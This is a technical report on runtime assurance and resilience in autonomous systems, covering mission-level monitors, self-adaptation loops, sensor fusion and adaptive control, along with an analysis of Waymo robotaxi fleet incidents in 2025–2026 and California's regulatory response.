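A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a vehicle that had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within its fuel budget. They injected faults into the high-level commands, so that the planner might skip a checkpoint or choose an overly long route. Their monitor predicts the next few steps of both the driving and the mission. If either would exceed its limits, the software rejects the command, and a fallback slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane.

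In 108 runs for each method, the faulty planner completed 44 per cent of missions by itself. Adding a Simplex system that checked only driving safety left the figure at 44 per cent, because that system had no information about checkpoints or fuel. The mission-level monitor raised it to 73 per cent. The planner in these runs followed fixed rules. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, a trained network chose the commands, and success rose from 28 to 75 per cent.

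Predicting four steps ahead instead of one raised the vehicle's mission completion rate from 52 to 72 per cent and reduced its use of the fallback from about 17 times per run to about five. However, in runs without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8 per cent of good commands, compared with 1 per cent for the one-step monitor.

Tsai and Hariri also analysed 30 failed missions. The fallback had started in all 30 but had not been enough, so they conclude that the weakness lay in recovery, not detection. That is mostly right, but in nine of the missions the monitor had also missed the mission fault or detected it late. The other 21 are clearer evidence that the fallback was inadequate. Breaches of the driving-safety limits occurred in 24 of the failures, and 21 happened in dense traffic. Slowing down in dense traffic may have caused some of those breaches, but the analysis doesn't separate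 them from breaches that would have happened anyway.

### Where a vehicle should stop

The usual last resort for a road vehicle is the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that the vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. In SAE International's levels of driving automation, a Level 3 vehicle may rely on a driver to take over, whereas a Level 4 vehicle has to reach this state by itself. The term covers stops anywhere from a parking bay to the middle lane of a motorway, because the risk is minimal only relative to the options the vehicle has left.

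Critics of fallbacks that stop the vehicle object that a stationary vehicle can be a hazard. Reaching a safer place to stop, however, may require more driving with a component that has just failed. Suppose that a vehicle standing in a live lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of being hit, and one on the hard shoulder has a 1 in 50,000 chance. The shoulder begins 400 metres ahead, an 80-second drive at 5 metres per second, and degraded driving has a 1 in 500 chance per minute of causing a crash. If help takes 20 minutes to arrive, the total crash risk is about 2 per cent for stopping in the lane and about 0.3 per cent for driving to the shoulder. If a remote operator can restart the vehicle within a minute, stopping in the lane is safer, with a risk of 0.1 per cent compared with 0.27 per cent for driving to the shoulder.

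The best stop therefore depends on how quickly the operator can respond, which the vehicle's designers don't control. A later section describes robotaxis that stopped in traffic and stayed there because operators responded slowly. The problem is worse in a fleet, because one cause can stop many vehicles at once, and they all need help from the same few people.

Some machines cannot use stopping as a fallback. The F-16 had to pull up, and a drone has to hover or land, which requires a working sensor and enough battery. An aircraft that stops on a runway is stable, but it blocks the next one to land. Hobbs and colleagues accept that run-time assurance is sometimes inappropriate.

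The other half of the objection is that stopping ends the mission. This matters less for a parcel than for medicine, but it bears directly on resilience. A fallback that always stops can satisfy every safety rule and still leave the supply robot beside the track until somebody cleans its lens.

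## Adapting and continuing the task

A robot that waits beside the track for a technician is safe but delivers nothing. To keep delivering, it has to change how it works, for instance by relying on other sensors, moving differently, learning what a dusty track looks like or handing its load to another robot. Software engineers call this self-adaptation, which *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) describes as adjusting to meet users' goals despite changes that are "hard or impossible to deal with before runtime".

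### The MAPE-K loop

A self-adaptive system has a managed part, which does the job, and a managing part, which changes how the job gets done. The usual design for the managing part, MAPE-K, came from IBM, which wanted computer systems to manage themselves. IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004), a set of slides, shows four functions (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) around a shared store of knowledge.

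When dust covers its lens, the supply robot might go through the loop like this:

- Monitor: the software collects position estimates from the camera and the wheel counter, and obstacle distances from the ultrasonic sensor.
- Analyse: the two position estimates disagree twice in a row, which raises the probability of a blocked lens to 0.87, as in the earlier calculation.
- Plan: the software compares stopping on the spot with creeping to the next stopping place by odometry.
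- Execute: it caps the speed and makes the planner take its position from the wheels.
- Knowledge: all four functions draw on a map of the stopping places, the probabilities behind the analysis and an estimate of how quickly odometry goes wrong.

The loop then starts again. After a technician wipes the lens and the two estimates have agreed for long enough, the switching rules described earlier return control to the camera.

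*ROSA* (2025), an architecture for self-adapting robots, keeps all the knowledge in one central database, and its four functions exchange information only through that database. This makes the functions easier to reuse on another robot, but one wrong entry, such as a stopping place that is now fenced off, can cause errors in every function.

Even a cheap robot can run the whole loop quickly. In *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry*, Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen (2026) fitted it into a single 50-millisecond control cycle on a simulated robot that follows a painted line. If the robot loses the line, it turns on the spot and gradually relaxes its test for the line's colour, but accepts a match only after several frames confirm it. If that fails, it drives back to a saved position and searches again. It recovered in 86.6 per cent of 119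 trials, with a median time of 3.3 seconds. The robot finds its way back by tracking features in the same camera's images, so the method doesn't help if something covers the lens.

### How far odometry can take the robot

The plan step depends on how long the robot can rely on its wheels. The earlier estimate of 86 metres is optimistic because it assumed a fixed heading error of one degree, and the heading error usually grows too.

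Suppose that one tyre is slightly soft, so the software overestimates that wheel's travel by 0.1 per cent, and that the wheels are half a metre apart. After s metres, the heading is wrong by 0.001s/0.5 = 0.002s radians. The sideways error adds up these heading errors along the way:

y = ∫ 0.002s ds = 0.001s².

This is only 10 centimetres after 10 metres of travel, but after 39 metres it reaches 1.5 metres, which is all the room the robot has. If the robot also starts with a heading error of one degree in the same direction, it leaves the track after about 31 metres. It could therefore creep to a stopping place 20 metres ahead, arriving about 75 centimetres off its line, but it should stop where it is if the next stopping place is 40 metres away.

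Driving more slowly reduces wheel slip but not the error from the soft tyre, which depends on distance. A gyroscope's error grows with time, so driving slowly makes it worse. An outside reference helps much more. If the site has posts along the track that the ultrasonic sensor can detect, measuring the distance to two successive posts would let the robot correct both its position and its heading. With enough posts it could finish the delivery, as long as the sensor can also detect people reliably at that speed.

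### Reweighting sensors

The robot can average the estimates from its camera and its wheels instead of choosing one. Each estimate gets a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of that sensor's error. If σ is 0.1 metres for the camera and 0.3 metres for the wheels, the camera gets 90 per cent of the weight. If dust raises the camera's σ to 0.6 metres, its share falls to 20 per cent without an abrupt switch between sensors.

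*SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more elaborate system of this kind for robots with a camera, a laser scanner and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The system weights the sensors separately for each direction of movement. In a long, plain corridor, a laser scanner measures the distance to the side walls well but gives little information about the robot's position along the corridor, so the system draws on the camera for forward movement only. When the researchers blocked the scanner's side view with cardboard, its weight in that direction fell to 60 per cent. When they covered it completely, its weight fell to 10 per cent in every direction and the camera's rose to 90 per cent. The system switches a sensor off if its contribution stays below 10 per cent for a few seconds. The largest position error in this ten-minute test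 was 18 centimetres.

In thick smoke, the camera and scanner work poorly, so a neural network estimates the robot's movement from the inertial sensor alone. The researchers sent a legged robot 2,966 metres around a university campus, through smoke, darkness, glass corridors and steep stairs, and its final position estimate was wrong by only 20 centimetres. However, the error at the end of a route can be smaller than the errors along the way. The test also doesn't show how long the robot could manage on the inertial sensor alone, because the other sensors were working for much of the route.

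Reweighting fails when a sensor is wrong but its estimated error stays small. If a smear shifts the supply robot's camera estimate by a metre and σ remains at 0.1, the camera keeps 90 per cent of the weight and the average shifts by 90 centimetres. The method still needs a monitor that can detect errors that σ does not reflect.

### Changing the controller after damage

Damage changes what a command does. If one of the supply robot's motors has lost half its power, a command to drive straight turns the robot, and a controller tuned for two good motors may correct too little or too late.

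NASA tried to solve this problem for aircraft with a neural network that learned in flight. The network added corrections to bring the aircraft's response closer to the intended one. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) reported tests on a modified F-15 in which software imitated a jammed tail surface. The network generally improved the response in pitch, but the pilots' corrections also tended to set off a rolling oscillation. An adaptive controller can apparently cause problems for a pilot who is adapting to the same fault.

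Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, did most of the work before the damage happened. They used a simulator to build a map of about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk, sorted by how much each leg touches the ground. After damage, the robot tries the gait with the highest value of

predicted speed + κ × uncertainty,

where κ sets how strongly to favour gaits with uncertain predictions. If the gait turns out slower than predicted, the software lowers its predictions for similar gaits too, then tries another. The search stops when the best gait so far reaches 90 per cent of the best remaining prediction. The robot coped with five kinds of damage, including a missing leg, typically in under two minutes and without diagnosing what was wrong.

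This approach needs a map that contains a suitable controller and a machine that can survive failed trials. A walking robot that stumbles can try again, but a drone that tries a bad controller may hit the ground. A drone is safer if its normal controller tolerates damage from the start. The propeller experiments described earlier suggest that the choice of control software makes a large difference to how well a drone does this.

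Restoring full performance immediately can also be a mistake. In *Resilience-enhanced control reconfiguration for autonomous systems* (2019), Oh studied a hovercraft whose thrust motor had failing insulation. Running such a motor hard may restore speed but wear it out before the trip ends. Oh added a parameter that adjusts the controller's strategy and an optimiser that sets this parameter according to what the mission still requires. A supply robot with a weak motor may do best to travel slowly all day.

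### A robot that learns from the person beside it

If dust is going to be common, it would be better to train the image model on dusty pictures. The main difficulty is getting correct labels during operation. Zhao and colleagues solve this for their inertial network by training it on position estimates from the camera and the scanner while those sensors are working well. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, studies a robot that gets its labels from a person.

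The robot, called CORAL, sorts objects from a conveyor belt into red, green and blue boxes. For each object, a classifier gives three probabilities that add up to 1. If the highest is at least 0.38, the robot's arm places the object. Otherwise a person does, and the classifier learns from that person's choice. Rimawi measures performance by the Autonomous Classification Ratio (ACR), the share of the last five objects that the robot handled by itself.

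The software can compute the ACR continuously because the calculation doesn't need correct labels. But for the same reason, the ACR counts every object that the robot sorted alone, including those it put in the wrong box. The threshold of 0.38 is barely above the one in three that random guessing would give. A robot that put every object in the wrong box with a confidence of 0.39 would have a perfect ACR of 1.

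Rimawi uses the ACR to divide the robot's operation into states. In the steady state, the robot has learned its task, and the lowest ACR in this period becomes the acceptable level. A disruption starts the disruptive state, in which the ACR falls to zero and then fluctuates as the system tries to recover. The robot counts as recovered once the ACR has stayed at or above the acceptable level for as long as the steady state lasted (30 objects in the experiments). Repairing the cause of the disruption starts the final state, which may include a second drop in the ACR.

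During recovery, the software decides for each object whether the robot should sort it or ask the person. Rimawi compared the robot's own 0.38 rule with three other policies that also factor in carbon emissions. One adds up weighted scores for speed, emissions and human effort. Another treats the choice as a game between a player who wants speed and one who wants low emissions, both of whom gain more if they agree. The last uses reinforcement learning. In the physical experiments, Rimawi ran each policy once, switching off the lamp above the belt and later switching it back on.

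| Policy | Sorted by robot, lamp on | Lamp off | Lamp on again | Recovered in the dark? | Recovered afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own rule | 79% | 53% | 49% | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted scores | 87% | 76% | 39% | No | No |
| Game | 84% | 74% | 43% | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 91% | 58% | Yes | No |

Rimawi ranks reinforcement learning first. In 100 simulated runs per policy with darkened pictures, it had the shortest average disruption, at 115 objects compared with 138 for the robot's own rule. When an attack altered the pictures' colours instead, disruption lasted between 62 and 65 objects under all four policies.

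The ranking is open to question because the learning policy's reward depends on the classifier's confidence, not on whether the object reached the right box. The policy also chooses how often to ask for help, so its 91 per cent may reflect fewer requests more than better sorting. The robot's own rule asked for the most help in the dark and recovered both times, although one run per policy is too few to draw conclusions.

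The clearest finding was that after the robot had learned to sort dark objects, its performance dropped again when the lamp came back on and restored the original lighting. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. When Rimawi alternated between normal and disturbed conditions, the robot's own rule left the ACR below the acceptable level about 26 per cent of the time in each of the first two disruptive states and about 60 per cent in each of the next two. With the reinforcement-learning policy, the figure never exceeded 15 per cent.

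Rimawi's remedy is to treat every repair as a new disruption and keep the recovery policy running. This shortens the relearning but doesn't prevent the forgetting. One proposal for future work is to keep separate models for separate conditions and choose among them. That looks more promising for the supply robot, which will alternate between dust and clean air all summer.

Engineers can also limit how much of a model changes. Moskalenko and Kharchenko (2024), in *Resilience-aware MLOps for AI-based medical diagnostic system*, froze the original network and attached small networks, called adapters, beside its layers. They prepared some adapters on artificial disturbances so that a few labelled examples would be enough to adjust the system later. In tests on medical images, this made the system more robust and quicker to adapt. Removing the adapters restores the original model exactly, which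 guards against permanent forgetting, but while attached, even a small adapter can change any of the model's answers.

### Reassigning work among several robots

If the site has ten supply robots, another one can collect the load of the robot with the dirty lens. Lynne Parker's ALLIANCE was an early design for this, and Prorok and colleagues credit it as the first solution to the problem of one robot's failure undermining a whole team. Each robot chooses its tasks based on its internal state and the conditions around it. A number called impatience rises while a task goes undone, and when it is high enough, another robot takes over the task, even if the failed robot never reported a fault.

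How much a team loses when a robot fails depends on how its members work together. Prorok and colleagues distinguish three kinds of teamwork. In coordination, robots mainly keep out of each other's way, so losing one of ten delivery robots reduces deliveries by about a tenth. In cooperation, the team may need a minimum number of robots. If it takes four robots to relay a radio signal across the site, losing one cuts the link. In collaboration, robots combine different abilities. If a drone finds targets and a ground robot fetches them, spare ground robots cannot replace the drone.

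Reassignment also needs spare capacity. If ten robots are each busy 80 per cent of the time and one fails, the other nine can do the same work by being busy 89 per cent of the time. If the ten were busy 95 per cent of the time, the remaining nine would need to work at 106 per cent, and undelivered loads would pile up. A dust storm is worse, because it can cover all ten lenses at once.

### How AutoAgent0 returns a car to normal driving

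Sometimes the best adaptation is a single unusual manoeuvre, such as reversing to get round an obstacle. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that surrounds an existing driving model and plans such manoeuvres when the model's own paths are unsafe or the car is stuck. A separate detector works out what is around the car, and fixed rules score each proposed path:

score = C × R × P × (5T + 5G + 2L)/12.

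C is 0 if the software predicts an imminent collision, and P is 0 if the path leaves too little time to avoid a pedestrian. R is 1 if the path ends in a lane, 0.5 if it ends on the shoulder and 0 if it ends off the road. T is 1 if the car keeps a safe time gap from everything around it, G measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the path ends near the centre of a lane. A path needs a score of at least 0.43.

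If none of the driving model's paths passes, recovery proceeds as follows:

1. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing or passing on the left.
2. Ordinary software generates versions of that manoeuvre within fixed limits on speed and sideways movement, and scores each with the same rules.
3. If a version passes, the car begins it. If none does, the vision-language model gets the reasons and chooses again, up to three times in all, after which the car brakes.
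4. During the manoeuvre, simpler checks can interrupt it if a hazard appears or the car stops making progress.
5. At the end, the software scores the driving model's latest paths. Normal control resumes if one passes, and otherwise another recovery begins.

The weights have some odd effects. A path that leaves too short a time gap to another vehicle can still pass with a score of 7/12, or 0.58. A path that ends on the shoulder, more than 1.5 metres from the centre of a lane, can score at most 0.5 × 10/12, or 0.42. The rules would therefore reject pulling over onto a hard shoulder, even though that is often the safest place to stop. In the main configuration, the rules check the car's position on the road only at the end of the path.

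The study tested the software on 200 simulated routes, half of them with unusual hazards. Each row of the table adds one part to the row above it.

| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule checks, braking if no path passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With a better picture of the surroundings | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

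Compared with braking, recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate by more than nine percentage points but nearly tripled the collisions. Moving past an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it, so whether the higher success rate is worthwhile depends on how serious the extra collisions are. The choice of manoeuvre clearly matters, because picking one at random led to fewer successes than braking and four times as many collisions.

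The return to normal control was often short-lived. Only 67 per cent of recoveries led to five seconds of healthy normal driving, and the car needed about 20 recoveries per kilometre. The simulator also paused while the vision-language model worked, typically for 4.7 seconds. A real car at 54 kilometres an hour would cover 70 metres in that time. It would have to brake before planning, and by then the traffic might have changed.

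### Why an update can invalidate earlier evidence

AutoAgent0 doesn't change the driving model's weights, so earlier test results still apply to it. If the supply robot's image model learns on the track, the model in use is no longer the one that passed the tests. Suppose it labels 9,800 of 10,000 test pictures correctly both before and after an update. Its accuracy is the same, but if the two sets of 200 errors don't overlap, it now mislabels 200 pictures that it used to label correctly, and some of them may show people.

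Frequent updates also leave little time to collect new evidence. A hundred robots running day and night log 2,400 hours between daily updates. Even with no failures, that is only enough to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 800 hours. The earlier target was one in a million hours. If each robot learns separately, there are only 24 hours of evidence for each of the hundred models.

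If the robot's parts are separate, changing one invalidates only some of the test evidence. Tests of the brakes and the wheel counter remain valid after the image model changes, but engineers can no longer rely on tests of a monitor that uses the image model's confidence, or on tests of the complete robot that depended on the old model's behaviour. Engineers therefore need to know which results depend on which version, as the later discussion of updating the assurance case explains.

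### Prepared options and open-ended learning

Bounded adaptation avoids much of this problem by letting the robot choose only among options that engineers have checked. With four modes (normal driving, slow driving, odometry and stop), there are at most 12 switches between them, and a team can test them all. With 15 modes, there would be up to 210. If each option also has adjustable speeds and distances, as in AutoAgent0, no team can test every version beforehand.

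The software then has to check each choice just before acting on it. RoboSAPIENS, a European research project, adds such a check to MAPE-K to form MAPLE-K. The L stands for "Legitimate", a component that verifies whether an adaptation meets all the safety requirements, according to *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025). The check can only be as good as the information it uses. AutoAgent0's success rate rose from 83.4 to 90.3 per cent when researchers gave it perfect knowledge of its surroundings.

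A bounded system can also run out of options. AutoAgent0 often stopped where a gap was too tight for any of its manoeuvres, and a robot with no mode for a flooded track can only stop and wait. Open-ended learning might find a way through, but nobody can test the behaviour before the robot has learned it. The lack of prior testing may be acceptable for CORAL, where a mistake usually puts a red object in a blue box and a person stands beside the belt, but it is much harder to justify for a robot that shares a track with pedestrians.

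The supply robot could get some of the benefit of both by adapting within its four modes on the track and saving the pictures that caused trouble. Engineers would label the pictures, retrain the model offline, and repeat the tests before deploying it, keeping the old version in case the new one did worse. The robot would learn about dust only through these updates, so until the next one arrived it would have to drive slowly by odometry or wait for someone to clean its lens.

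## What happened when robotaxi fleets met unexpected conditions

A robotaxi company runs thousands of vehicles on public streets with much the same software, so one event can affect many of them at once, whereas a single supply robot can wait beside its track for a technician without causing much trouble. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, which drove over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Between December 2025 and November 2026, these cars encountered a power cut, closed freeway lanes, a holiday crowd and floods. Recall filings, official hearings and news reports show fairly well what the cars did, but Waymo has not released some of the most useful figures.

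### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but when the software is uncertain, the car may request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that replies came late. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

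Waymo's robotaxis stalled 1,593 times during the December power outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which cites data that Waymo gave the state. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the data probably count some cars more than once, since 1,500 cars would be about half of Waymo's national fleet. There was roughly one long stop for every four or five of the 7,000 crossings at dark signals, though ordinary traffic jams may have caused some of the stops.

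People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports a 53-minute wait on one call.

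People had to intervene to get the cars off the roads. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be removed, and that the company complied. Waymo paused the service, instructed the cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves. A stopped car's own sensors can't detect that hundreds of others have stopped too. Waymo could have monitored the whole fleet simply by counting unanswered requests, and it presumably had that count before the mayor phoned.

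At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic. Without those durations, nobody outside the company can plot the recovery curve or calculate how much service the city lost.

### Why a safe stop can fail when hundreds of cars make it

When a single robotaxi reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out, stopping to ask a remote helper is a sensible fallback, because other drivers can go round the car and the helper answers within seconds. When many robotaxis stop at once, other drivers may be unable to get past and helpers may take longer to answer.

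Suppose each car in a hypothetical fleet of 800 needs 30 seconds of remote help every ten minutes. The fleet then keeps an average of 800 × 30/600 = 40 helpers busy. If the cars need help independently of one another, the number needing it at any moment has a standard deviation of √(800 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6, so 60 helpers would almost always be enough. But a power cut affects all the cars at once. If it triples the rate of requests, the company needs 120 helpers, which is 13 standard deviations above the usual average and far more than a manager planning from ordinary days would have seen.

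The table shows what happens to the 800 cars if the company has fewer than 120 helpers, assuming that requests are evenly spaced and each car drives for 170 seconds between 30-second calls.

| Helpers on duty | Wait before each reply | Cars waiting | Cars in contact with a helper | Cars driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | None | 0 | 120 | 680 |
| 80 | 100 s | 267 | 80 | 453 |
| 60 | 200 s | 400 | 60 | 340 |
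| 40 | 400 s | 533 | 40 | 227 |

The fraction of the fleet waiting equals the fraction of the 120 helpers who are missing. With only 40 helpers, which would be just enough on an average day, two-thirds of the cars are waiting at any moment, and each waits nearly seven minutes.

A real street would be worse because the waiting cars stand in junctions and traffic lanes. They hold up other robotaxis, which may then also ask for help, and the crews who could move them have to drive through the same jam. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith noted that pictures of the power cut showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Helpers may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Smith also suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected all the advice they received. Waymo reported a backlog,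 which suggests instead that the helpers were overloaded.

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute, or one from each of 3,000 cars every 21 minutes. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is enough. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Sharing agents among cities helps in a local power cut, as long as requests from the other cities stay at normal levels.

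After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also gave its hotline dispatchers more training and a way to prioritize urgent problems. The outage information is probably the most effective change because it reduces requests for help, and halving the requests has the same effect as doubling the helpers. It also means that the cars make more decisions without human confirmation, though that confirmation was never perfect. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

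### Driving into closed freeway lanes

The cars recognised an unusual situation at the dark signals and stopped, but on freeways in the spring of 2026 they kept driving when they met ramp and lane closures. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes 13 cases. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones without recognising them. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

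Waymo says that in the May cases its cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that detects the cones but swerves between them to avoid something else needs a different repair from one that doesn't detect them. More helpers would have made no difference in either case, because the software did not treat the closed lane as a reason to stop and request help.

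Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, so the car could become more careful before it was certain. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, started to reopen freeway service on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June. Shared software explains both the groups of similar errors and the speed of the repair.

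The repair wasn't enough. Three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an imminent hazard to public safety. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been offering freeway rides in five areas. Waymo responded that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"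 warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

The June update may have reduced the rate of errors, despite three new entries after four and a half months. Checking this would require a count of the closures that the cars passed correctly, which the recall filing doesn't include. Still, the entries show that a completed recall is weak evidence that a perception problem has gone away. Construction crews can lay out cones and signs in many ways, so an update that handles last month's closures may fail at the next one.

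### The gridlock of 4 July

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks on 4 July 2026. When they tried to leave, Waymo's cars blocked junctions and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). Dozens of the cars got stuck in and around the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed (*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). More than 30 blocked the event's only parking area for hours, according to KQED. Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to reach and clear the cars (*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Trock, 2026).

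The robotaxis did not cause the whole jam. Uber, which competes with Waymo, blamed Waymo in a letter to the city, but Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, points out that more people came than expected and that many of them drove. The dead batteries are harder to excuse, because they turned slow cars into obstacles. If a waiting car's computers and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts (an invented figure), a car with 10 kilowatt-hours left can stand for about three hours and twenty minutes. That may be enough on a normal evening but not in a jam of this length. The car's software should therefore consider the remaining charge when deciding whether to enter a crowded area.

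Some of the cars also drove over lit fireworks. Accounts differ on whether one or two caught fire, and nobody reported an injury. The news reports don't establish whether the software failed to detect the fireworks or detected them and classified them as harmless.

Waymo said congestion disrupted normal operations, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. That explanation does not cover why so many cars were near a scheduled event, how many had low batteries, or what Waymo changed afterwards. Lurie asked the state for new standards, including proof that driverless cars are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic.

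### Floods and the decision to stop the service

The first flood case was a different kind of failure, because the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Its software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car only slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this defect. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

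Heavy rain flooded San Francisco's streets on 18 November. Waymo had monitored the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets, and another broke down at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars couldn't get through and caused traffic jams. The car at Oak and Cole may have stopped because it detected the water, and the one at Bayshore and Industrial may have driven into it, but the reports don't confirm either explanation.

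The service was still paused at 3 p.m. It must have resumed within days, because *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Waymo paused it again on Monday 23 November, before the next storm arrived. Five days earlier, Waymo had paused service only once streets were flooding, so it seems to have learned from that storm.

Suspending the whole service is a fallback for the fleet. It keeps passengers from getting stuck in a robotaxi, but nobody gets a ride, which is the same drawback as having a robot park beside the track. This may well be right for a severe storm in which the city was already asking people to stay at home, but it relies on a forecast. Meteorologists can predict heavy rain a day ahead, whereas nobody predicted the substation fire, so a company that suspends service for storms still needs cars that can get out of the road by themselves.

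### The case for cautious stopping

Waymo has good reasons for making its cars stop when they are unsure, because a wrong guess at a dark junction can kill someone, while a needless stop usually causes a delay of about a minute. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when fewer cars were sending requests, and reports that they worked during smaller power cuts. It now says it is refining them "to match our current scale", which implies that the right amount of caution for each car depends on how many other Waymo cars are on the road.

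Waymo's wider record also counts in its favour. By December 2025, its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and the company credits them with improving road safety. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California were among the groups that supported its expansion in 2026. San Francisco's trains and trams also coped badly with the power cut and had to reduce services.

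But this kind of safety record is based on crashes, and most of the harm described here came from delay. A crash rate doesn't include an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late, and one very bad day hardly changes an average over 100 million miles. Waymo could be much safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic and still recover poorly from a citywide disruption.

A rule that robotaxis must always get out of the way would be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver's car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally the better way to reach a minimal risk condition, and dragged her about 20 feet because its software had not recognised that she was underneath. The California State Assembly notes that Cruise lost both of its permits to run cars without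 a human operator. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, whereas many of Waymo's cars in the power cut should have moved, because the right choice depends on what is under and around the car.

### Rules for the whole fleet

State approval has not so far involved testing how a fleet recovers. In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and on 14 August, six weeks after the fireworks, they approved its expansion. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that they judged whether a written passenger safety plan met the state's requirements. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December power cut. The staff ruled the objection out of scope because road safety is the DMV's responsibility.

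Earlier in 2026, the DMV had adopted rules that apply more directly to fleets. They set standards for remote operations staff and let officials close an emergency area to driverless cars (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can request that a fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The longest reported wait in December was about 100 times the new 30-second limit.

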